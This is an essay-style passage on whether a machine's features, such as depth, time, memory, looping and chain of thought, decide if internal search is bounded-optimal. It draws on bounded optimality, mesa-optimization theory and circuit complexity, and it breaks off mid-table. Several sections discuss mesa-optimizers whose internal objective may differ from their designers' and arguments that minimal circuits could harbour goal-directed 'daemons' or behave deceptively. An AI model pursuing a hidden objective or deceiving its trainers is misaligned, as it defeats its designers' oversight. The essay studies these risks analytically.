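# Does the choice of machine determine whether internal search is bounded-optimal?

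## Machines, programs and internal search

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs that must act with limited time and memory. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine does better in the same environment. Suppose one chess program must move within a millisecond of receiving a position and another has a minute. DeepMind's chess system AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in its match against the engine Stockfish (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). At that rate, a program can examine 4.8 million positions in a minute but only 80 in a millisecond. A middlegame position usually offers thirty or forty legal moves, so 80 positions allow one look at each move and a few of the replies. With a minute, it makes sense to try out lines of play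 and compare where they lead, but with a millisecond, the better program may be one that matches the position to a stored pattern and plays the move that usually works there.

A neural network is a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network scores well on some task, so nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand. That procedure may amount to many rules of thumb, or it may include a search through possible actions each time the network runs. Researchers in AI safety care about the difference because a network that searches must contain some measure of what it is searching for, and that measure may not be the one its makers intended. The machine's features include its depth, its memory, and whether it can loop or write out reasoning. How far these determine which kind of procedure is best depends a good deal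 on what one means by "machine" and "search".

### Agents, machines and programs

The standard definitions come from Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, who wanted a notion of rationality that a real computer could meet. In their account an agent receives percepts and produces actions at successive time steps. The agent function is the bare mapping from everything perceived so far to the next action:

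f : O^t → A

Here O^t is the set of possible percept histories up to time t, and A is the set of actions. The function does not specify how the agent arrives at an action. A includes doing nothing, which is what a program appears to do from outside while it is still calculating.

The machine, which Russell and Subramanian call the architecture, is a fixed interpreter M. At each time step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the new percept, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns an updated state and an action. The program l belongs to L_M, the set of programs that M can run. Running l on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). The same program can produce different functions on different machines, since a slow machine may still be returning null actions after a fast one has returned a move.

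Each machine can therefore produce some agent functions and not others. The ones it can produce are the feasible functions:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Feasibility is a stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible on M only if some program on M returns that output in time. Perfect chess is computable because a program can search every line to the end of the game and pick the best move. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program might take 10^50 times too long. On an ordinary computer under tournament rules, it would run out of time and lose its first game, so the agent function it actually produces is very bad.

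To compare programs one needs a score. A utility function U assigns a number to each possible history of the environment, and the value of a program is the utility of the history that it brings about:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

If the designer faces a range of environments instead of a single one, V is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities. U belongs to the designer. The program may contain a representation of it, but nothing in the definition requires that. The bounded-optimal program is then the one with the highest value among those the machine can run:

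l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

The older ideal of perfect rationality takes the maximum over all agent functions, feasible or not, so it does not depend on M. Restricting the maximum to L_M guarantees that a solution exists. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, or 2 raised to the power of about 67 million. Only a small share of these play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters, though they do not identify it.

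V depends on the machine, the environment and the utility function together, and a change in any of them can change the best program. Tic-tac-toe needs no search on any machine, because a few simple rules play it perfectly. The utility function matters just as much. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one network design both to strengthen a leading chess engine and to predict the moves, including blunders, that human players on the website Lichess would make. Search adds little to the prediction of human moves. An earlier system called Allie matched 55.7 percent of them without search and 55.9 percent with it, while the largest of the new networks matched 57.1 percent without search. Testing whether the machine determines if search is best therefore requires holding the environment and the utility function fixed and varying only M.

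A program affects V only through its actions. Two programs that make the same moves at the same times therefore have the same value, even if one searches and the other reads its moves from a table. They rank equally under bounded optimality unless the machine has room for only one of them. A table of good moves for every chess position would need vastly more than eight megabytes, whereas the code for a search procedure is short but takes time to run. "Search is bounded-optimal on this machine" can mean that some best program searches or, more strongly, that every best program does. The stronger claim is the more interesting one, and proving it requires showing that no program without search can produce equally good actions within the same limits.

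### Search, stored rules and look-ahead

The usual definition of search inside a program comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The cap is the result of a human designer's search among possible shapes.

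They took the example from Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, who credits it to Abram Demski and adds a harder case. Filan's liver is complicated, and almost any change in how it works would leave Filan with less money in the bank, but it would be odd to say that the liver maximizes Filan's bank balance. Filan concludes that a good definition of an optimizer should refer to a system's internal workings, so that one could inspect a program and tell whether it is an optimizer before running it. Looking back later, Filan knew of no definition that does this. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition exists.

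A rival approach, set out in *The ground of optimization*, ignores internals and defines an optimizing system by its tendency to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. But a chess program that wins from a huge range of positions by table lookup would seem to meet this definition as easily as one that searches, so the definition doesn't help distinguish them. The structural definition is the one to use for the question of what happens at run time, even though its boundaries are vague.

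Internal search is best understood as generating or comparing several options at run time and choosing among them by a represented measure of how good they are, such as a predicted chance of winning. A heuristic program makes no such comparison and maps situations to actions by stored rules. Many networks finish by scoring every possible output and picking the highest, but that alone should not count as search. Otherwise, an image classifier that picks "cat" over "dog" would be searching, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers in general do not optimize.

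Look-ahead lies between heuristics and search. It means computing with future states or moves before acting, and it is weaker than search because a program can look ahead along one line only. A puzzle from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, shows the difference. White can give up a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. A heuristic program might play the knight move because sacrifices near a cornered king often work. A program with look-ahead would play it because it had computed the rook's mate on h4. A searching program would also follow up other first moves and find them worse. All three play the same move, so they can't be distinguished from a record of the game. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line and say they did not test whether the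 network compares lines, which they would call search.

*Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, makes nearly the same distinction with another pair of terms. Optimization is direct when a system works out its answer afresh for the situation at hand, and amortized when it applies a mapping learned from earlier solutions. It is called amortized because training takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little, so the computation is spread over many uses. Making the choice during training and storing the result in the weights is also called precomputation. A system can combine direct and amortized optimization. For example, AlphaZero's tree search uses a trained network to decide which moves to focus on, so it searched only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

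### Neural networks as programs

We treat a neural network's architecture and the conditions under which it runs as the machine, and its weights as the program. Russell and Subramanian divided the two differently in their worked example, a mail-sorting device whose program was a sequence of whole neural networks. Counting the architecture as part of the machine suits trained systems better, because training can vary the weights but normally nothing else.

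Most of the networks at issue are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, each with its own list of numbers. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, each of the board's 64 squares is a token. Each transformer layer first moves information between tokens through components called attention heads, then updates each token's numbers separately with a small feed-forward network. The layer's output is the next layer's input. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the input to one output.

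The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It takes in a board and returns a probability for every legal move, using the same 15 layers however difficult the position is. Each layer needs the result of the one before, so the number of layers limits the serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. With one pass per move, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess, and a newer Leela network with the same number of layers won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

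Training is the approximate search for l_opt. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. It is usually some form of gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that improves the score on the training examples. If the trained network runs an optimization process, such as a search over plans, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

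Russell and Subramanian proved that a learned program can, with high probability, come within ε + 2ε_q of the value of l_opt, where ε bounds the error in the learned rules and ε_q bounds the error in the estimates of how good those rules are. But their proof covers simple sequences of rules from a provably learnable language, and it does not carry over to gradient descent on a transformer. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can miss an excellent program surrounded by poor ones. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to matter especially for search, because a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before any of it improves the score.

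The training score may also differ from the utility one cares about. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the move-choosing part of Leela learns to match how often a tree search visited each move, rather than learning directly from wins and losses. The best possible program by that score is the closest imitation of the search that 15 layers allow, which is a very pure form of precomputation. Any procedure found in a trained network is therefore imperfect evidence about the best program for winning games, because training may have stopped short of the optimum or aimed at a slightly different one.

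The machine includes the conditions under which a network runs, as well as its layers. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares three ways of running AlphaZero's trained network with the same weights. The first runs the network once on the current position and plays the move with the highest probability. The second runs it on the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best predicted result. The third is the standard tree search, with 400 simulations per move. The second method is already a search one move deep, performed by the code around the network, whether or not the network also searches internally. Whether "the system" searches therefore depends on where one draws its boundary.

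### Four machines

Research on the question mostly compares four kinds of machine:

- A single forward pass offers a fixed number of layers, with no way to go back and nowhere to write anything down.
- A looped or recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, or carries its internal state from one time step to the next, so that it can take more steps than it has layers.
- A model with chain of thought is a language model that writes reasoning text and reads it back before it answers.
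- A model inside an outer search program supplies suggestions and evaluations, while hand-written code generates the options and makes the final choice.

Chain of thought lets a language model continue a calculation that is too long for one forward pass. Each pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so every later pass can use the intermediate results the model has written out. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* therefore distinguishes search within one forward pass from search across several passes linked by the written tokens.

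In AlphaZero, the outer program is a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and favours moves with few visits so far, high probability under the network, and good predicted results. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the estimate to update the values of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

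In extreme cases, a machine's design determines whether it searches internally at all. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a purely tabular model, which learns a separate answer for every input, can never be a mesa-optimizer. They also mention TreeQN, a network with a tree search built into its architecture. The disagreement is about architectures between these extremes. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* argues that powerful search is quite hard to implement inside a network that runs a fixed-length pass without recurrence. One reader replied that nobody really knows what architecture direct optimization requires, and that the space of feed-forward networks is too rich to rule it out.

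These machines are hard to compare fairly because moving from one to another usually changes several things at once. A language model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning runs about a thousand extra forward passes, which gives it more total computation, a longer serial chain, and text that serves as memory. Likewise, AlphaZero with 400 simulations evaluates more positions than AlphaZero with one, and it also organizes them in a tree. Any of these differences could improve performance, and only experiments that vary one at a time can separate their effects.

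## When run-time search beats stored rules: the formal arguments

Russell and Subramanian used a mathematical model to lengthen the time limit without changing anything else about the machine. They modeled a simple agent that faces one decision at a time, such as which bin a letter should go into. Its program is a sequence of decision procedures. Each procedure has a run time t, the number of steps it needs to recommend an action, and a quality q, the expected reward of taking that action immediately. The machine runs the procedures in order, and when time is up it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

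The theorems treat each procedure as a black box that may contain a stored heuristic or a search. Suppose the designer has a heuristic of quality 0.5 that takes 1 step and a search of quality 0.9 that takes 10 steps. An agent that has no answer at the deadline scores 0.

### Deadlines and the cost of time

If the deadline falls at a known time t_d, a single procedure is enough:

r* = argmax of q_i over all procedures with t_i ≤ t_d

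The agent acts on the best procedure it finishes, so no sequence can score higher than the best single procedure that fits within the deadline. Running that procedure alone achieves the same score. The best choice is the heuristic with a deadline of 4 steps and the search with a deadline of 12, and the switch happens at exactly 10 steps.

Often there is no deadline but every step costs something, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. If each step costs c, the best program is again a single procedure:

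r* = argmax of (q_i − c·t_i)

The heuristic is then worth 0.5 − c and the search 0.9 − 10c. The search takes nine more steps and adds 0.4 in quality, so it is worth running only if c is below 0.4/9, or about 0.044.

A faster machine has the same effect as a later deadline or a smaller penalty per step. The machine would have to run 2.5 times as fast for the search to finish by a deadline of 4 steps. Russell and Subramanian count deadlines as part of the utility function, because a deadline describes what the designer loses by acting late. For a single forward pass, the limit is part of the machine, since the network has to produce an output after its last layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

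The result changes when the agent doesn't know the deadline in advance and learns of it only from a signal that arrives when time is up. The value of a sequence is then an average over the moments at which the signal might come:

V = Σ_i P(the deadline falls after procedure i finishes but before procedure i+1 does) × (the best quality so far)

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 steps. An agent that runs the heuristic and then the search has its first answer at step 1 and its second at step 11. On average, it scores (10/20) × 0.5 + (9/20) × 0.9 = 0.655. The heuristic alone scores (19/20) × 0.5 = 0.475, and the search alone scores (10/20) × 0.9 = 0.45. Running the heuristic first delays the search by one step, which lowers the average score by 0.045, but it gives the agent an answer to use during the ten steps the search takes, which raises it by 0.25.

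| Time limit | Heuristic alone | Search alone | Heuristic, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at step 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deadline at step 12 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of 0.02 per step | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Cost of 0.06 per step | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Deadline anywhere from 0 to 20 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.655 |

With these two procedures and a uniformly distributed deadline, search alone is never the best program, because the mixture beats it whatever the range of deadlines. The mixture also beats the heuristic alone when the latest possible deadline is past step 11.

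Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always a best sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality and ends with the best one available. They also give algorithms for finding it, and the general one takes on the order of n²L steps for n procedures with a total run time of L. In a simulated mail sorter, they chose from 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 and accuracy that rose with run time. Without extra hardware, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7 percent when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. The advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular. A sequence helps because the deadline is unpredictable, and a long average deadline wouldn't produce the same effect.

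### Memory can replace time

The heuristic's quality of 0.5 depends on how much the machine can store. Suppose the environment contains N equally likely situations and the machine has room for K answers, which training has found by running the search in advance. Looking up an answer takes one step, and in situations outside the table the program uses the old heuristic. Its average quality is then

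0.5 + 0.4 × K/N (for K ≤ N)

If K reaches N, the program achieves the full 0.9 in one step. It then does as well as the search under a 12-step deadline, and better if time is penalised at all. Giving the machine more time doesn't change this. Search therefore need not be the better choice on a machine that runs longer, and in a small environment it won't be.

When the table covers only part of the environment, search scores higher than the table with its heuristic if c is below (0.4/9) × (1 − K/N). If the table holds nine tenths of the situations, this threshold falls from 0.044 to 0.0044. A third program, which looks up the situation and searches only if it isn't in the table, does better than both. With c = 0.02 per step and K/N = 0.9, search alone scores 0.70, the table with its heuristic 0.84, and the table with search as a fallback 0.86.

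### How training should divide its effort

That example ignored the training needed to find the stored answers, and training is limited too. Hubinger and colleagues built a toy model of how to allocate it. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The environment has N instances, and each requires a completely different policy.

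Training can spend its bits on tuning stored behaviour. A bit of tuning for one instance does nothing for the others, so each instance receives only 1/N of the effort. Alternatively, training can build a search procedure that supplies x bits of optimization at run time. This costs f(x) bits once, and the search then works on whichever instance comes up, so every instance receives the full x. The best amount of search is the one that maximizes the total per instance:

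x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x, subject to f(x) ≤ P

The derivative with respect to x is 1 − f′(x)/N, and setting it to zero gives f′(x*) = N. Training should keep improving the search until the next bit of run-time search would require N bits of training, which could instead give every instance one more bit of tuning.

To see the effect of N, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. Then 2x* = N, so x* = N/2. With 4 instances, the optimum is 2 bits of search. Each instance receives 2,499 bits of tuning and 2 of search, or 2,501 in total, compared with 2,500 if training builds no search. With 100 instances, the optimum is 50 bits of search. Building it uses 2,500 bits of the training budget and leaves 75 bits of tuning per instance. Each instance receives 125 bits in total, compared with 100 without search.

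Hubinger and colleagues note that x must have some maximum, because the trained program has limited computing power when it runs. The machine sets that maximum. Suppose it is 10 bits. With 4 instances the limit has no effect, because the best program uses only 2. With 100 instances the best program uses all 10 and reaches 99 + 10 = 109 bits, so it loses 16 of the 25 bits that search would have added without the limit. A more powerful machine would lead to more search in the diverse environment, with 100 instances, but not in the one with 4.

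More training doesn't reduce the best amount of search in this model, because the training budget P doesn't appear in the condition f′(x*) = N. It does reduce the share of the bits that search supplies. With a hundred times the budget and 100 instances, the best search still supplies 50 bits, but stored tuning now supplies 9,975.

The optimal amount of search depends heavily on f. With f(x) = x², the first bits of search need almost no machinery, so the optimum always includes at least a little. If a search procedure needs 400 bits of machinery before it can do anything, then f(x) = 400 + x² for any x above zero, and search is worth building only when N is greater than 40. The optimum is then no search in the environment with 4 instances, but still 50 bits in the one with 100.

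A more serious problem is that the model assumes every instance needs a completely different policy. In chess, the rule of keeping the king safe helps in an enormous number of positions, so a bit of tuning used to learn it is not divided among them. The effective N is therefore much smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels, and that many of their assumptions are questionable. The model gives a good reason to expect more search in more varied environments, but we can't use it to work out how much variety a given machine needs before search is worthwhile.

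### Time penalties, short programs and saved state

Hubinger and colleagues also consider how the training process and the architecture affect the choice between search and heuristics. They expect a penalty on running time to disfavour search, because it favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training. This agrees with the time-cost theorem, in which a high enough c makes the heuristic best.

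They expect pressure towards short programs to do the opposite. Suppose the task is to get through one long, complicated maze. A program that lists every turn is longer than one that can find a path through any maze. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it may produce the path-finder even though it has only used the one maze. A weaker form of this pressure exists whenever a network is too small to store everything that would help it.

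The ability to store and reuse intermediate results should also favour search, because it lets a network continue a calculation past the point at which it would otherwise have to answer. Recurrent networks can do this, and a language model gets a similar benefit from writing out its reasoning.

An ordinary forward pass has a strict time limit, which counts against search, and limited storage, which counts in favour of it. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) argues that the time limit matters more. The argument from short descriptions is strongest when computation is unlimited. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order, which is hopelessly slow on any real computer. A network has perhaps 50 serial steps and a fixed amount of working memory, and whatever it uses for search is unavailable for running a better policy.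 Vendrov also doubts that training pushes networks very hard towards short descriptions, since they have so many weights. Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities for a heuristic to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

Part of the dispute that followed was about what "search" means. Vendrov means evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that search is any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution, and that good methods spend little of their effort enumerating candidates. People who solve hard problems mostly think about subproblems and analogies, and may consider only a few dozen possible solutions. By the definition used here, a program that compares even a few options by a represented measure is searching. Vendrov's argument is persuasive against programs that compare thousands of options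 within a forward pass, but much weaker against programs that use heuristics to choose three or four to compare. Another reader expected networks to learn many heuristics and an efficient search that relies on them.

### Minimal circuits

Boolean circuits offer one way to make the time-penalty argument precise. A boolean circuit is a network of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. They call this speculative and don't prove it.

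The conjecture grew out of a narrower question. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", a program with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals. Intuitively it couldn't, because a daemon has to work out whether it should solve the problem, and during training the answer is always yes. A circuit with the "yes" already built in would be smaller and perform equally well. One way to prove this would be to find a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller circuit without one. But the daemon's calculations may be so entangled with the rest of the circuit, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could remove them.

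Christiano's intuition applies to reasoning about whether to solve the problem, but not to reasoning about how to solve it. A circuit that compares chess moves by their chances of winning has no ulterior goal that one could remove to save gates. To rule out mesa-optimizers in general, one would have to show that a smaller circuit can always store the results of the comparison instead of computing them.

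Three months after the conjecture appeared, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a reason to doubt it. A circuit might have to classify an image using a set of training examples supplied in the input. If only a few sets of examples can occur, the smallest circuit is probably a lookup table. But the table grows with every additional set, while a learning procedure stays the same size. With enough possible sets, training a classifier at run time takes a smaller circuit than storing the table, and that training is a search over possible classifiers. This is the same trade-off between K and N as before.

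Hubinger then combines many such tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them at random. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the collection is also the smallest for the combined task. If that circuit's internal search produces a deceptive classifier for even one of the original tasks, then the minimal circuit for the combined task behaves deceptively. One reader noticed that the proof never uses the premise that the circuit searches, so it would transfer any other property of the circuit's behaviour just as well. The formal argument therefore does not support the claim that minimal circuits search. That claim rests entirely on the plausibility of examples like image classification.

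A second reader found the examples unconvincing. The reader argued that people use machine learning because they can't directly write a program that recognizes images, but the minimal circuit is the best one that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. It could therefore have a policy built in instead of learning one. With several tasks, it could identify the task and run the stored policy for it. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. For a large enough set of such functions, a table of answers would be enormous, and it is hard to see what would beat gradient descent. The reader agreed that the minimal circuit would not be a table, but still expected it to be a combination of very good heuristics.

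A table for every possible 40-bit input has about a trillion entries. By a standard construction, a computation of t steps fits into a circuit of roughly t² gates, so a search that takes 10,000 steps needs about 100 million gates, far fewer than the table. The table is shallower than the search, however, because a circuit can check all the table's entries in parallel with fewer than 50 layers of gates. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for the shallowest circuit than for the smallest, though a shallow circuit could also compare many options in parallel. Neither count rules out a set of heuristics smaller than both the table and the search, and whether one exists depends on the problem.

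### Programs that tie

The table of scores contains two ties. With a deadline of 4 steps, the heuristic alone and the heuristic followed by the search both score 0.5, because the machine cuts the search off after three steps. A program that starts a search every time and never finishes one is therefore bounded-optimal. With a deadline of 12 steps, the search alone and the mixture both score 0.9.

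One of Russell and Subramanian's examples contains more ties than they point out. They have three procedures, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and a deadline equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds. Running the first two in order scores 0.25, the best possible. Adding the slowest procedure at the end doesn't change the score, because it would finish at 14 seconds, after the last possible deadline. Running only the 5-second procedure also scores 0.25, because it finishes in time half the time. Likewise, in their chess example, any program with the best expected score counts as bounded-optimal.

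These ties raise an objection to the whole question. Bounded optimality depends only on a program's actions, so a searching program and a non-searching one that do equally well can both be bounded-optimal. Even a proof that a network is the best program its machine can run wouldn't show whether it searches.

The objection is correct, but its importance depends on how scarce resources are. A penalty of 0.02 per step gives all three programs in the table different scores. A shortage of memory can also break ties. Ties remain when the machine has time or memory to spare, as an ordinary computer does when it plays tic-tac-toe. A single forward pass has a strict limit on depth, but the network gains nothing by finishing early because all its layers run anyway. A pointless search therefore carries no penalty unless another part of the network could make better use of those layers.

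Programs that score the same in one environment can differ greatly in another. The list of turns and the path-finder tie on the single training maze, but only the path-finder gets out of a new one. Safety researchers care most about the difference between search and stored rules in new situations like this, which the original score doesn't cover. Which of the tied programs a network learns depends on the training process, including any bias toward short descriptions.

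### What a faster machine changes

The sudden switch at 10 steps makes the best program look very sensitive to the machine. Russell and Subramanian thought that strict bounded optimality might be too demanding to allow many general results, so they also defined a looser standard. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and asymptotic bounded optimality does the same for agents. A program l meets the standard on machine M if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

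V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is the same machine running k times as fast, or with k times the memory. n is the complexity of the environment, and V* is the program's worst score across environments of that complexity. The program may run on a faster machine than its rivals, but the same k has to be enough however complex the environment becomes.

The worked example has no n that varies, but it shows how the comparison works. With a deadline of 4 steps, the search scores 0 on M and 0.9 on a machine 2.5 times as fast, so it passes even though the heuristic is strictly the best program on M. With a deadline of 12 steps, the heuristic fails because it is a stored rule, and no increase in speed raises its score above 0.5.

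The mixture does best. On a machine only 10 percent faster, its heuristic finishes before step 1 and its search at step 10, so at every deadline it does at least as well as the best program for that deadline on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian prove a general version of this. They take the best program for each of a series of deadlines, each twice as long as the last, and run them in order. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program matches or beats the best program for any deadline on the original machine. If answers lose value with time, the program also needs a quality threshold at which to stop.

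By this standard, moderate differences in speed don't determine whether to use heuristics or search, since one program that uses both is good enough across the whole range. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will usually be stable in this way, except on machines so small that a slight change to them alters the best design, or so powerful that they can compute perfect decisions.

Under the asymptotic standard, a difference between machines matters only if no constant speed-up can make up for it. Suppose that finding a path n steps long takes n operations in sequence, and that a network allows 15. A path of 30 steps then requires a machine twice as fast, and a path of 1,500 steps requires one a hundred times as fast, so no single k is enough for every path. The standard ignores an increase from 15 layers to 60, because that is only a fourfold speed-up. It does count letting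 the network loop, or write out its reasoning for as long as the problem requires, because that removes the fixed limit on sequential operations. Constant factors can still be decisive in practice, because real problems have a limited size, and four times the depth may be enough to find a particular chess combination. The example also assumes that the n operations have to happen in sequence. Some problems can be solved in fewer sequential steps, and circuit complexity studies which ones.

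## What theorems about depth rule out

Adding 16 numbers one after another takes 15 steps. Adding them in pairs, then pairing the totals until one remains, still takes 15 additions but only 4 rounds. Circuit complexity studies which problems allow this kind of shortcut. A circuit's depth corresponds to the number of rounds, so many processors working in parallel can quickly solve a problem that has shallow circuits of moderate size. A forward pass runs on plenty of parallel hardware but has few rounds, so theorems about shallow circuits establish limits on what it can compute, whatever its weights.

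### From layers to circuits

A circuit accepts inputs of one length only. Complexity theorists therefore study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how fast depth and size grow with n. Polynomial size means at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. Six classes of problems matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The gates accept any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
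- NC¹ allows depth proportional to log n, again with polynomial size, but each gate accepts at most two inputs.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n.
- NL allows the same memory, but the computer may guess at each step, and it succeeds if some sequence of guesses does.
- NC allows polynomial size and a depth of any fixed power of log n.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

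Each class contains the ones before it:

TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ NC ⊆ P

A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within TC⁰. In each layer, an attention head can score all n² pairs of the n input tokens at once. It then uses the scores to take a weighted average over up to n tokens, and the feed-forward network updates each token separately. Only the sum inside the average has more terms as the input grows, and majority gates can add n numbers in constant depth. Each layer therefore has constant depth, and so does any fixed stack of layers.

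The argument assumes that the network's width and its number of layers and heads stay fixed as the input grows. It also assumes that each value in the network has at most c·log n bits of precision, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. That is enough to store a token's position but not a whole input. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20.

The exact depth depends on which gates are allowed. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) keep precision fixed and allow only gates with at most two inputs, so adding T numbers takes log₂ T rounds. A transformer with L layers, T tokens and width D then has a depth of order L(log T + log D). They also use this measure to bound the depth of real models.

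TC⁰ circuits probably can't decide, for every n, whether a list of n rearrangements returns five cups in a row to their original order. This problem is complete for NC¹, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, TC⁰ would equal NC¹. The cups are a finite automaton, a device with a fixed set of states (here 120 arrangements) that reads one symbol at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists two more problems that a transformer can't solve if it answers immediately. Deciding whether one node of a directed graph can reach another is complete for NL, and solving linear equalities is complete for P. Each impossibility holds only if the class in question differs from TC⁰.

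### What written steps add

Let t(n) be the number of tokens a model writes before it answers an input of length n. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with that many written tokens. The main theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in order t steps. SPACE(s) contains those it can solve with order s cells of memory. A second upper bound is that every problem in CoT(t(n)) can be solved in time of order t(n)² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors. Each written token can do the work of at least one Turing machine step.

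| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Order log n | Only problems in L |
| Order n | All regular languages, including the five cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little. If L differs from NL, that many steps are too few for directed reachability, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem that they help with. On the order of n² steps are enough for directed reachability. Polynomially many steps are enough for every search that runs in polynomial time, though Merrill and Sabharwal expect that many passes through a large model to be impractical.

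The proof that written steps help constructs a network in which each written token records one step of the Turing machine. To take the next step, the network has to find what the machine last wrote in the current cell of its tape. Attention can count moves along the tape, but because it averages, it returns the count divided by the number of tokens so far. Cell 3 may appear as 3/7 at one token and 3/10 at another. The network forms the vector (x, y, −x, −y), with x = 3/10 and y = 1/10, and scales it to length 1. The denominator cancels, so x = 3/7 and y = 1/7 give the same vector.

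The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the cell numbers match. For cells 2 and 3 it is 0.99, and for cells 100 and 101 it differs from 1 by about five billionths. Ordinary attention would give such close scores nearly equal weight. The construction therefore assumes saturated attention, in which a head gives equal weight to the tokens with the highest score and none to the rest. It also assumes that a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself, and that each layer can normalize a chosen part of its input rather than the whole input. Precision may grow as c·log(n + t(n)) bits. The upper bounds don't need the assumptions about attention and normalization, so they also apply to transformers with more ordinary designs, for which the construction may not work.

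Chain of thought can help a transformer even if its precision doesn't grow. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that a transformer with finite precision and a constant number of layers can use chain of thought to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

### Search by doubling

If a fixed number of layers can't decide reachability in general, one might conclude that a forward pass can't search. But it can search a long way. Take a path through nodes numbered 0 to 16, with an edge from each node to the next. A program that follows the edges one at a time needs 16 steps in sequence. A faster program keeps a table R_k, in which the entry R_k(i, j) is true if node i can reach node j in at most k steps. The table R₁ contains the edges themselves, and every node reaches itself. The program then doubles the range:

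R_2k(i, j) is true if, for some node m, R_k(i, m) and R_k(m, j) are both true

| Round | Steps covered | Farthest node known from node 0 | Midpoint used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | none |
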